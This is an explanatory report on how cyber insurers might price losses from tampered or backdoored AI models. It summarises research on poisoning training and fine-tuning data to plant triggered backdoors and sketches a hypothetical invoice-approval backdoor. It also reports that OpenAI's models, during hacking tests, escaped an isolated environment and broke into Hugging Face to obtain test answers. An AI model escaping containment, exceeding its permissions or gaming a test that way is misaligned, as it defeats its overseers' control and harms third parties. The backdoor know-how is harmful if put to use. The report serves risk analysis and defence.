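# How insurers might price the risk of compromised or backdoored AI models

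## What cyber insurance covers and how companies obtain AI models

Cyber insurance pays for a company's losses from attacks on its computer systems or data, and from accidental failures of those systems. Insurers sell it mostly to businesses, either as a separate policy or as an endorsement, a short addition to another commercial policy. Many policyholders now use AI models to write computer code, answer customers or check invoices. What a model does depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone who alters the weights, or the data and software around them, can change what the model does for every company that uses it. An insurer's underwriters, who decide whether to cover a company and at what price, can learn very little about that kind of loss from old claims records.

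### The parts of a cyber policy

Cyber insurance policies differ between insurers, but most combine two kinds of cover, according to *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a survey of the market by staff of the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, and liability (third-party) cover pays for claims that others make against the policyholder.

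First-party cover pays for the response to an incident, including technicians to work out what happened, and letters and call centres for people whose data leaked. It also pays to restore lost data and software, and replaces the income a company loses while its systems are down (business interruption). Most policies also cover extortion, including ransoms. First-party claims made up 62% of the cyber claims Munich Re was actively managing, according to its *Cyber insurance* (2026). In ransomware cases, where criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, Currat and colleagues cite Munich Re data in which business interruption makes up 51% of the cost.

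Liability cover pays for lawyers and damages when customers or business partners sue over a security breach or a leak of personal data. It also pays for the company's defence against regulators, and for fines where the law lets insurers pay them.

Dependent business interruption cover, which some insurers call contingent, is meant for income a company loses when a supplier's systems go down, even though its own systems are untouched. The insurer Beazley gives its customers the example of ransomware that shuts down a cloud provider's entire network. According to *Dependent BI*, a guide by the broker Ryan Specialty, most modern standalone policies include some form of this cover, but they differ widely in which suppliers and events count. Currat and colleagues, however, write that the cover is not standard and is often limited to suppliers named in the policy. S&P Global Ratings observed in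 *Soft Market, Hard Reality* that competition has recently led some insurers to widen it.

Dependent cover suits an outage at an AI provider much better than it suits tampering. A tampered model will usually keep answering, so the company may lose money from wrong answers without any interruption. Swiss Re notes in *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* that AI models can fall within policy definitions of computer systems. That would help a policyholder argue that tampering with a model is an attack on a covered system, but the policyholder would still have to show that the policy covers the kind of loss that resulted.

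### Neighbouring kinds of insurance

Several other policies could pay for part of the damage. Technology errors-and-omissions insurance protects firms that sell software or technical services against claims that their work was faulty. For example, the insurer Corvus covers claims over a "wrongful act" in technology or professional services. General liability insurance pays when a company's premises, products or operations injure other people or damage their property. Crime insurance covers money a company loses to theft or fraud, and property insurance covers physical damage to its own buildings and equipment. Cyber policies generally exclude bodily injury and physical damage because general liability and property insurers have traditionally covered those losses.

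Suppose someone alters the model a manufacturer uses to check invoices so that it approves false ones from a particular supplier. The cyber insurer would probably cover the cost of investigating, but the stolen money looks more like a crime insurance loss. Standard cyber policies often exclude this sort of fraud or sharply limit what they pay for it, according to the US National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose annual market study Hinton (2026) summarised in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*. If the manufacturer bought the tool from a software firm and sues, the firm will turn to its errors-and-omissions insurer. If the model had been running a furnace, the property insurer would also have a claim to consider.

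Insurers did not design cyber insurance policies with compromised or backdoored AI models in mind. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI's Growing Risks?* (2026) nevertheless concludes that existing cyber and general liability policies cover many AI risks, and that insurers lack reliable data to predict those risks.

### Limits, renewal and the chain of insurers

Every policy has a limit, the most the insurer will pay, and nearly every policy has a deductible, the first part of a loss, which the policyholder pays. Cyber insurers often call the deductible a retention. For example, Coalition (2026), a specialist cyber insurer, covered the town council of Barton-upon-Humber in England for up to £250,000 in the year from 1 June 2025, with a retention of £2,500 and a premium of £177 before tax. If a covered incident cost £40,000, the council would pay £2,500 and Coalition would pay £37,500.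 If it cost £400,000, Coalition would pay only £250,000.

Even if Coalition spent every pound of premium on claims, it would need about 1,400 policies like this one to pay for a single loss at the full limit. Those premiums would fall short if a single cause led to such losses for many of the 1,400 policyholders in the same year, a danger insurers call accumulation risk.

Large companies buy far more cyber insurance than smaller ones. Swiss Re estimates that their coverage limits average about $120 million in the United States and $90 million in Europe. Its claims database shows that about ten losses a year over the past five years would have exceeded the U.S. average.

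Cyber policies usually run for a year. At renewal the insurer can raise the price, change the wording or decline to continue. This helps when the risk changes quickly, but it works less well for tampering that stays hidden. A specimen policy, Hiscox's *Cyber Coverage Part* (2019), covers an incident that first occurs on or after a "retroactive date" and that the policyholder discovers during the policy period. Suppose someone altered a model in 2024 and the company found out in 2027. Under wording like this, the 2027 policy would pay if the alteration counted as a security failure and the retroactive date was early enough. An underwriter who sells a policy today is therefore taking on the risk of tampering that happened years ago, before the company was a customer.

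A company usually buys its policy through a broker, who represents it, gathers information about its systems and approaches insurers. The insurer then passes part of the risk to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers. S&P Global Ratings counts cyber among the lines of insurance that insurers reinsure most heavily. The most common arrangement is a quota share, in which the reinsurer takes a fixed percentage of the premiums and pays the same percentage of the claims. Reinsurers are also selling more excess-of-loss cover, which pays only when the insurer's losses exceed a set amount.

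S&P Global Ratings expects reinsurers to set the underwriting standards for the whole market because so much of the exposure ends up with them. If reinsurers began to ask which AI models policyholders use, insurers would probably have to add the question to their application forms. Even a company that doesn't intend to make a claim would then be asked at its next renewal.

### The size of the market

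Swiss Re projects worldwide cyber premium of $16.4 billion for 2026 and $17.1 billion for 2027. Munich Re's *Global Cyber Risk and Insurance Survey 2026* (2026) puts the 2025 total at nearly $15 billion, but the rating agency AM Best attributes a figure above $16 billion to Munich Re, according to Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). The market is small enough that 137 large companies claiming in full, at Swiss Re's average American limit, would use up the worldwide premium for 2026.

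About two thirds of that premium comes from North America, and the best recent figures are for the US. US domestic insurers wrote nearly $7.5 billion of cyber premium in 2025, up from $2.75 billion in 2020, according to Hemenway (2026), *Cyber Direct Premiums Are Up but Majority of Policies Are Endorsements*. Foreign insurers that sell into the US bring the 2025 total to about $9.46 billion.

The loss ratio for US cyber insurance, the share of premium that goes to claims, rose from 48.7% in 2024 to 53% in 2025. AM Best noted that it had not passed 50% since the wave of ransomware during the pandemic, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Prices meanwhile fell for eight quarters in a row. Loss ratios varied widely among insurers, and Hinton lists Berkshire Hathaway at 88% and Beazley at 16%. No comparable worldwide ratio seems to exist, though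 AM Best describes a slight rise over three years in a market that remains profitable.

A loss ratio of 53% leaves 47 cents of each premium dollar for commissions, staff, reinsurance, profit and any rare event that has not happened yet. It is hard to judge from past results whether that is enough. Currat and colleagues report the view that insurers charge too much because they are uncertain, and the opposite view that they charge too little because no truly systemic cyber event has tested them.

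Most cyber losses are uninsured. Currat and colleagues cite an estimate that insurers cover only about 1% of the world's economic losses from cyber incidents. Other estimates put those losses anywhere from $1 trillion to more than $10 trillion a year, and the 1% is plausible only near the bottom of that range. If the American loss ratio held worldwide, insurers would pay out roughly $8 billion a year, which is less than a tenth of 1% of $10 trillion. According to Swiss Re, 60–70% of large corporations have a cyber policy, compared with 10–20% of small and medium-sized firms, so a tampered model could harm many businesses that have no cyber insurance.

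### Three ways to obtain a model

Companies rarely train a large model from scratch. Most start from a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another organisation has built, and obtain it in one of three ways.

A company that uses a hosted model sends requests over the internet to the provider's computers and never holds the weights. Most business customers of OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude use them this way. The provider decides when to change the model and can also change the filters and standing instructions around it. Some providers let customers stay on a dated version for a time, but customers have to trust that the model behind the label hasn't changed. They can test how the model behaves, but only the provider and anyone it chooses to admit can examine the weights.

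An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, such as Meta's Llama models or Alibaba's Qwen models. A company that uses one keeps a copy on its own or rented machines, and the copy stays the same until someone with access to those machines replaces it. This protects the company from a bad update at the source, but repairs aren't automatic either, so each company has to learn of any fault and act on it. Anyone can inspect the published weights, but they consist of billions of numbers, and an engineer can't predict from reading them how the model will behave in every situation. Many companies also download a version that a third party has compressed or retrained, so they rely on that party as well as the original developer.

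An embedded model comes inside software that the company buys for some other purpose, such as screening job applicants or keeping accounts. The vendor chooses the model, either renting a hosted one or building in an open-weight one, and can switch models without the buyer noticing. The buyer can rarely inspect the weights and may not know which model the product uses.

| How the company gets the model | Where it runs | Who controls updates | Who can inspect the weights |
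|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Provider's computers | The provider | The provider and those it admits |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Company's own or rented computers | The company | Anyone, for the published file; the company, for its own copy |
| Model inside bought software | Usually the vendor's or a model provider's computers | The vendor, and the provider if the vendor rents the model | Usually the vendor or the provider, seldom the buyer |

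The categories overlap in practice. For example, a cloud firm may run an open-weight model for a customer. Anyone can study the published weights, but the customer cannot easily check that the cloud firm is running those exact weights.

How a company obtains a model also affects its insurance. First-party cover is broadest for incidents on the policyholder's own systems, which is where tampering with a downloaded model happens. If a hosted or embedded model is tampered with, this happens at a supplier, where the policyholder may have only the narrower dependent cover and the underwriter can see least. Currat and colleagues write that insurers have limited visibility into the controls at their policyholders' vendors, and less into those at the vendors' own suppliers. Insurers increasingly ask for an inventory of vendors, but a list of software products will not show which models are inside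 them unless someone asks for that too.

Underwriters may also be too confident in what they know. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five reported a mature way of governing AI systems that act on their own. The two surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap between them is at most weak evidence of overconfidence.

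For ordinary cyber incidents, underwriters can draw on past claims, of which US domestic insurers reported 56,323 in 2025. Claims involving AI remain limited, according to Swiss Re, and a hidden change to a model may not lead to a claim for years. What would an insurer need to know to price the risk that someone has tampered with a model its policyholder relies on?

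## What makes an AI model compromised or backdoored

Before an insurer can price tampering, it has to decide which events count. A model is compromised if someone has altered its weights, training data, files or the system that runs it for users without authorisation. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, deliberately put into a model, that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase in the input. Users will probably notice cruder tampering if it makes the model worse for everyone, but ordinary tests can easily miss a backdoor because the model works normally until the trigger appears.

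Suppose 400 firms download the same open-weight model and use it to approve invoices. Before they downloaded it, someone altered the weights so that the model approves any invoice containing a certain phrase, even if the firm never ordered anything. The model handles all other invoices as well as before and passes every firm's tests. Criminals who know the phrase then send false invoices to as many of the firms as they can find. Each step in this hypothetical case has some support in experiments or in incidents on public model sites.

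### Tampering and other failures

A model is compromised or backdoored if someone altered it or its supply chain without authority. An untampered model can also approve a false invoice or fail to handle a genuine one, so these errors alone don't show a compromise.

| Event | Example with invoices | Unauthorised alteration? |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | The model approves any invoice that contains the secret phrase | Yes |
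| Ordinary error | The model misreads a delivery note and approves a bill for missing goods | No |
| Gradual loss of accuracy (drift) | Suppliers adopt new invoice layouts, which the model reads badly | No |
| Prompt injection | A fraudster hides an instruction to approve payment in the invoice's text | No, only the input is hostile |
| Outage | The model is unavailable and invoices pile up | Usually not |

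Prompt injection is easy to confuse with a backdoor. In invoice fraud, for example, both can involve special text that a fraudster puts on the invoice. An investigator with a clean copy of the model could run the same invoice through it. A hidden instruction would probably work on the clean copy too, but a backdoor's trigger should have no effect on it. This check is harder with a hosted model, because the customer has no copy to compare.

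Under this test, a model is compromised if an employee of the developer secretly plants a backdoor, because the employee has no authority to do so. If the developer itself decides to plant one, the model has a backdoor but nobody has exceeded their authority. The victims would then have a complaint about fraud or a defective product, and a policy that covers only unauthorised changes might not pay.

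Specialists in AI insurance already separate most of these events. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum's *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a report from the cyber-risk modelling firm CyberCube, sorts AI incidents into six families. Wrong outputs and bad automated decisions each have their own family, while a compromised foundation model is in the same family as outages. Data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from, appears both in that family and in a family of hostile attacks that includes prompt injection.

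In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a finer list of 55 threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They judged that eight of the products publicly offer cover for data poisoning, the same number as for hallucination, where a model presents false information as fact. They counted marketing language and general phrases such as "AI Model Error" as offers of cover, so the figure does not show that all eight products would pay a data poisoning claim. A claims handler would have to apply the actual policy wording, often knowing at first only that a payment went out that should not have.

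### Poisoned training data

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web, in a stage called pretraining. Anyone can publish a web page, so outsiders can influence what the model learns. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia.

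Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would be an impractical amount for the largest models. Souly's team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text, each containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model produced gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

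Training on 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 were not enough. The larger models were not protected by training on much more clean text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model to a task. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, using OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

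An underwriter therefore shouldn't treat a model's size as protection. But producing gibberish is much simpler than approving selected invoices, and Souly and colleagues didn't determine whether complex behaviour needs more poisoned data. They also didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. In a separate experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

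### Poisoned fine-tuning data

A company may fine-tune a downloaded model on its own records together with examples from an outside supplier. It might reasonably test the supplier's examples first by training a model on them alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that this test can miss a backdoor.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, but a model's output can carry traces of its instructions that another copy of the same model picks up in training. A fresh copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72%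 of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

Longer training on the poisoned lists alone did not produce this result. Using 20 times as many of them also failed, leading to German answers at most 4% of the time.

The effect also appeared when the poisoned answers came from a book instead of another model. The team trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which Michael asked for a bird and the answer was a bird name no longer in use. Only 8.1% of its answers to Michael on other subjects sounded like a 19th-century writer's. This rose to 71.9% when the team added 20,000 examples with bird names that are still in use.

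A third experiment trained a model on examples of cheating on small tasks, with an instruction that made passing the grading the only goal. After training on the cheating examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that instruction were harmful or hostile, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples showed cheating and the rest were clean, the rate was 15.7%. Most answers were still harmless, but someone who tested only the cheating examples would have seen little of this effect.

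Clarke's team offers a simple explanation. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German. The clean lists contain the same task without the name and without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. They express this in a formula:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here L is the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present, and n<sub>p</sub> and n<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples. The value of q ranges from 0, for unrelated clean examples, to 1, for clean examples that match the poisoned ones except for the trigger. The constants a and c reflect how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger.

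With the team's illustrative values (a = 50 and c = 1,500), L is about 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises it to about 76%, but adding unrelated examples leaves it at 3%. This fits the German experiment, where replacing the clean lists with general instruction data produced no German answers. Clarke and colleagues treat the formula as a simplified hypothesis, and it doesn't explain why another small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B, learned the trait without clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned examples.

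A firm that fine-tunes an invoice model would supply closely matching clean data from its own genuine invoices. The supplier of the other examples could test them alone and honestly report finding no problem. However, Clarke's team used small models and poisoned data it had made itself, and did not test pretraining. Nobody has shown that this happens with a large commercial model.

During training, developers sometimes use instructions like the one in the cheating experiment to keep bad behaviour from spreading to normal use. Clarke's team warns that the instruction could itself become a trigger. A developer could then release a model with a hidden, triggered fault that nobody had planted. The model would look backdoored to a customer, but it would not be compromised under the test above.

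### Files, add-ons and suppliers

An attacker who can change files where a developer or user stores a model can replace its weights with an altered version, without touching the training data. A digital signature can help users notice if the weights were replaced after the developer signed the model, but it can't prove that the model was sound when it was signed.

Attackers can also compromise an AI system through its add-on components. These include adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change how a model behaves, and connectors, which let the model use a company's email, databases or payment software. A firm might check where its main model came from but never ask about an adapter that an employee downloaded later. An underwriter who asks only about the main model would also miss the adapter.

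Some model files can also contain code that runs when a user loads the file. Attackers have put malicious code in files on public model sites, and a standard scan may have missed some of it, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Such code could steal passwords or install ransomware without changing the model's answers. This is probably the easiest kind of model tampering to cover under a cyber policy, because the result is malicious software on the policyholder's computers.

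Attackers can also compromise models through the sites that distribute them, such as Hugging Face, a public platform where developers share models. In a case from Prompt Risk DB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, a researcher opened an unverified Hugging Face account under another company's name. Employees of the company thought the account was real, joined it and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change. The researcher didn't have to break into Hugging Face's or the company's computers, so an underwriter who asked only about the security of those computers would have missed the weakness.

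Customers of a hosted model depend heavily on the provider's security. An intruder in the provider's systems could alter the weights, or the instructions and software around them, and customers would receive altered answers without having installed anything. The number of policyholders harmed at once would depend on how many use that provider and that version of the model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

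Hugging Face has had at least two serious security incidents. In 2024 it detected unauthorised access to the part of its platform that hosts AI applications, and suspected that someone had reached secrets stored there (Dataconomy, 2024). These secrets included access tokens, which work like passwords for software.

In July 2026 an AI system acting on its own broke into part of Hugging Face's production systems. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on a data-processing machine. The AI system collected credentials and moved into several internal groups of computers over a weekend. Its log contained more than 17,000 events.

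Five days after that disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the hacking ability of models including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse such work and kept them in an isolated environment, but they found a way onto the internet and then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

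Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had altered its public models, datasets or applications, and said it had verified that its own software packages were clean. The difference matters to an insurer because a lack of evidence is weaker than a completed check, and the company published its disclosure within days of the attack. The disclosure also didn't say whether the stolen credentials would have let the intruder change public models. On the published evidence, the intruder broke into an important supplier but did not compromise a model.

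The breach also shows why a definition should not depend on a criminal motive. Laux and colleagues, who class the breach as a bad automated decision, observe that AI blurs the line between malicious and accidental acts, which cyber policies often rely on. If OpenAI's models had altered a popular model on the site, a policy that required a malicious attacker might have led to a dispute. A policy that depended only on whether the change was authorized would have been easier to apply.

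### Known losses

The poisoning results come from laboratories, where researchers chose the trigger, prepared the data and knew what to look for. The malicious files and the intrusion involved real platforms. None of these accounts reports an insured loss from a backdoored model.

Laux and colleagues illustrate their six families with real incidents, none of which involves a poisoned model. For the family that includes compromised foundation models, their only example is a loss of access to a model nobody had tampered with. Anthropic's Fable 5 went offline under pressure from the US government three days after its release in June 2026 and returned on July 1.

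Criminals can also obtain fraudulent payments without compromising a model. Laux and colleagues describe how fraudsters used faked video and voices to impersonate executives of the engineering firm Arup on a conference call. An employee authorised 15 transfers worth about $25.6 million. The fraudsters needed no access to any model that Arup used. Criminals who can use such methods have less need for backdoors, which is a reason to expect few backdoor losses for now.

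A fraudster on a video call has to deceive one company at a time, but in the invoice case a single alteration to the model reaches 400 firms, and the criminals can take a small amount from each. Each firm might record the payments as ordinary supplier fraud, and a crime insurer could settle dozens of the claims before anyone noticed that all the firms used the same model.

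## How one event becomes many claims

The invoice claims are an example of accumulation risk, in which one cause leads to claims from many of an insurer's policyholders. The Geneva Association (2023), an insurance research body, warns that one cyber incident can lead to claims under property and liability policies as well as cyber ones. Currat and colleagues quote an industry definition under which the losses can also span several years and countries.

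### What counts as accumulation

A policy limit caps what an insurer pays on a single enormous claim, but limits give less protection when one supplier's outage causes many claims, because the insurer's total then depends on how many of its customers rely on that supplier. In 2025 an attack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, which reportedly had no cyber insurance. If it had bought a policy, the limit would have capped its insurer's payment. The same year, ransomware hit MUSE, software that airlines share to check in passengers at Heathrow and other airports. S&P Global (2025) quotes a description of that attack as many small and mid-sized claims from one supplier's outage, spread over dozens of insurers.

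Ordinary claims can also rise without a common cause, for example if ransomware gangs become more skilled, and it may be hard to tell at first whether a rise in claims has a common cause. Attackers hit the British retailers Marks & Spencer, Co-op and Harrods in 2025. Snape reports no confirmed link between the incidents in *How AI-fueled cyberattacks could drive a new wave of risk clustering*, but a specialist at the insurer Tokio Marine HCC saw signs of a campaign against companies with similar technology and suppliers. The claims are an accumulation if the attackers got in through a shared supplier, but if they picked one retailer after another, the claims are separate and the insurer can raise its prices at renewal.

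Insurers often call accumulation "systemic risk", but economists use that term for a threat to the economy or the financial system. Either risk can exist without the other. A small insurer that covers 300 dental practices could fail if the booking software they all use stopped working, with little effect on the economy. A failure that hurts millions of uninsured businesses could do great economic damage but produce few claims.

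### Why pooling breaks down

Insurance works because the combined losses of many policyholders are easier to predict than the losses of one. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 2% chance per year of a $100,000 claim. It should expect 200 claims a year, costing $20 million. If the claims are independent, the number will fall between about 172 and 228 in 19 years out of 20.

Now suppose each firm's separate risk is only 1.5%, but there is also a 1% chance each year that a shared supplier fails and half the firms claim. The average is still 200 claims a year. In most years the insurer pays about 150 claims and looks very profitable. In the year the supplier fails, it pays about 5,150 claims, or $515 million, which is nearly 26 times the annual average. Insuring another 10,000 similar firms would double that loss.

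The general formula for the variance of the average claim across n similar policies is:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{X}) = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1-\rho}{n} + \rho\right)$$

Here σ² is the variance of one policy's claims and ρ is the correlation between any two policies. The first term shrinks as the insurer adds policies, but the second doesn't. In the example, ρ is only about one eighth, yet it raises the standard deviation from 14 claims a year to about 500.

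Property insurers face the same problem with hurricanes and manage it by covering buildings in different places. *Reducing Cyber Catastrophe Risk*, a CyberCube study by Asiedu, Fullam and colleagues, explains why this works less well for cyber. Florida, the world's largest hurricane exposure, accounts for 10.8% of US homeowners' premiums, whereas Amazon Web Services has about 31% of the world cloud market and Windows runs on about 72% of desktop computers. In the study's model, spreading policies across regions reduces the 1-in-200-year loss by only 2%. Spreading them across different technology suppliers reduces it by 37%, but few policyholders depend on just one cloud provider, so an insurer would struggle to build such a portfolio.

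Rainer Böhme and Gaurav Kataria distinguished two kinds of correlation in a 2006 paper, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* summarises. Internal correlation is the tendency of computers inside one firm to fail together. Global correlation is the tendency of separate firms in an insurer's portfolio to suffer losses together. A dishonest employee can damage much of one firm's network but rarely anyone else's, so insider attacks have high internal and low global correlation. Worms, which spread by themselves between computers, can have high correlation of both kinds.

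Internal correlation affects whether a firm wants insurance. If its computers break down independently, repairs are a steady expense that it can pay without insurance, but if they all fail at once it may need help. Global correlation affects the price, because the insurer needs more money in reserve if many firms could claim in the same year. The easiest risks to insure therefore have high internal and low global correlation. The altered invoice model has high correlation of both kinds, since it handles all of a firm's invoices and 400 firms use it. These firms would have good reason to want insurance, but it would be expensive to provide.

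### How modellers estimate a shared loss

Insurers can estimate ordinary claims from past ones, but they need a separate model for catastrophes, according to a white paper by the Cyber Industry Steering Group, an insurance industry body. Currat and colleagues report that three firms supply most of the commercial catastrophe models.

A modeller begins by listing single points of failure, such as cloud providers, operating systems and security software. The modeller then works out which policyholders depend on each one, using scans of their public systems, application forms and market shares. This map is never complete because a policyholder may not know what its own suppliers use.

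The modeller then estimates how often each supplier might fail or suffer an attack, how many of its customers would be affected (the footprint), and how long they would be offline. *Triple threat* (Georgiou, 2024) describes a simpler model, built by Beazley, Munich Re and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, that leaves out how often attacks happen. It breaks an attack into four stages, from first entry to final damage, estimates the share of companies where the attack succeeds at each stage, and multiplies these shares to get the footprint.

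Next come the terms of each policy. In slightly simplified form, Georgiou's team calculates the payment to an affected company as:

$$\text{payment} = \min\big(\text{limit},\ \max(0,\ d\,r\,g\,s + c - D)\big)$$

The outage lasts d days, r is daily revenue, g is the profit margin, s is the share of revenue the outage stops, c is other costs, such as restoring data, and D is the deductible. A company with daily revenue of $300,000, a 40% margin and half its sales stopped loses $60,000 of profit a day. After ten days and $250,000 of other costs, its loss is $850,000. With a $100,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the insurer pays $750,000. If the outage lasts 20 days, the insurer pays the full $1 million limit.

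A commercial model repeats this for every policy in thousands of simulated years and ranks the years by total loss. In a run of 10,000 years, the loss in the 50th-worst year is the 1-in-200-year loss. An insurer has a 0.5% chance of a loss at least that large in any one year. European rules use the same threshold to set insurers' capital.

The result can look more precise than it is. The footprint came from expert judgement, and when Georgiou's team increased it by 50%, the total loss also rose by 50%. Their outage times drew partly on claims data, but those claims came from attacks on single companies.

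### The CrowdStrike outage

The largest recent test of these methods was an accident at CrowdStrike, which sells security software with deep access to Windows. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent customers a faulty file of rules for detecting attacks.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a new type of rule that had 21 fields, although the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier rules accepted anything in the last field, so the program never used the missing value and testing didn't reveal the problem. One of the new rules required that value, so the program tried to read beyond the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had not released the file in stages, which would have exposed the fault on a small number of machines first.

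Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Many of the affected devices belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike issued a fix within about an hour, according to *A Closer Look* (2024) by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, but staff had to repair many crashed machines by hand. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July.

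*CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), by Parametrix, which monitors and insures cloud services, covers the largest American companies except Microsoft. It estimates that the CrowdStrike outage affected 125 of them and cost six airlines alone about $860 million. Digital Watch, summarising a *Financial Times* article, puts the total damage at $15 billion, most of it uninsured.

Estimates of the insured loss were much lower:

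- CyberCube put it at $400 million to $1.5 billion worldwide, including CrowdStrike's own insurance.
- Guy Carpenter's worldwide range was $300 million to $1 billion.
- Parametrix expected insurers to pay 10–20% of the Fortune 500's losses, or $540 million to $1.08 billion.
- Beazley's chief executive expected a total in the low single-digit billions, according to Insurance Insider's *Microsoft/CrowdStrike industry loss likely in low single-digit billions*.

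Property Claim Services, which compiles insurance loss data, classed the CrowdStrike outage as a cyber catastrophe, meaning that it expected insured losses above $250 million, according to Artemis' *PCS designates CrowdStrike as a cyber catastrophe loss event*. Artemis also reported that Coalition estimated losses of $270 million to $960 million for the US alone.

Waiting periods explain part of the gap between total and insured losses. Business interruption cover usually starts only after an outage has lasted a set time, which Guy Carpenter puts at 4 to 12 hours. A company with an eight-hour waiting period that restored its systems in seven hours could claim nothing for lost income. Larger companies often had long outages, but their insured losses were reduced by high deductibles and by limits that were low compared with their losses.

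The cause also kept insured losses down. No criminal had stolen data or demanded a ransom, so companies had little to spend on investigators, letters to customers or data recovery. Some policies covered accidental failures only up to a sublimit, and others didn't cover them at all. The timing helped too, because the update arrived just after midnight in New York and a fix was ready before the American working day began.

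A year after the CrowdStrike outage, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that its financial effect on insurers had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*). The company PERILS and the industry body CyberAcuView run an index of US cyber losses that might have settled the amount, but it began to include accidental events only on 1 October 2024, after the outage (PERILS, 2024).

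### Flaws that someone has to exploit

A flaw in shared software can put more organisations at risk than CrowdStrike's faulty file did and still produce fewer claims. An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. If researchers found a critical flaw in it and its maintainers released an emergency fix, every cyber insurer would have policyholders at risk, but there might be few claims.

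CrowdStrike's faulty update itself disrupted customers' systems. A security flaw in PHP, by contrast, would harm a site only if someone attacked it before the owner installed the fix. An insurer that counted only the policyholders using PHP would know how many could be affected, but little about how many were likely to be.

Claims could still arrive after a quiet first week, because an intruder can enter before the fix and wait. Sites that closed as a precaution might also lose income. Some cyber policies pay for a shutdown that a company orders to prevent an attack, while others require an actual attack or failure.

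### One event or many

After a shared failure, insurers and their customers may disagree about how many events took place. Many policies and reinsurance contracts have an aggregation clause, which treats related losses as one event. The deductible and the limit then apply once instead of to each loss.

Suppose a firm in the invoice case pays 40 false invoices of $8,000 each, and its policy has a $10,000 deductible. If each payment is a separate event, the insurer owes nothing. If they form one event, the loss is $320,000 and the insurer owes $310,000. When losses are large, the firm does better if each payment is a separate event. With three false invoices of $800,000 each and a limit of $1 million per event, the firm would collect only $1 million for one event but $2.37 million for three, unless the policy also caps the total for the year.

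The same question arises between insurer and reinsurer. If 100 of the firms share an insurer and each claims $200,000, the insurer owes $20 million. Its reinsurer might have agreed to pay losses above $5 million per event. The reinsurer would then owe $15 million if the claims count as one event and nothing if they count as 100 separate events.

Small differences in wording can decide such cases. In *Axa Reinsurance v Field* (1996), Britain's House of Lords held that an "event" happens at a particular time and place, whereas an "originating cause" can be a continuing state of affairs. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center argued that two planes meant two occurrences, each with a limit of about $3.5 billion. In 2004 juries found one occurrence for some of the insurers and two for others, because the insurers had agreed to different wordings.

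A backdoor would be difficult to classify as one event or several. Someone alters the model once, but the frauds may happen months apart, at different firms, and perhaps be committed by different criminals. Under a clause based on an originating cause, the frauds would probably count as one loss, but under a clause based on an event, a reinsurer could argue that each fraud was a separate event. Some contracts also limit an event to losses within a fixed period, which could split a slow series of frauds into several events.

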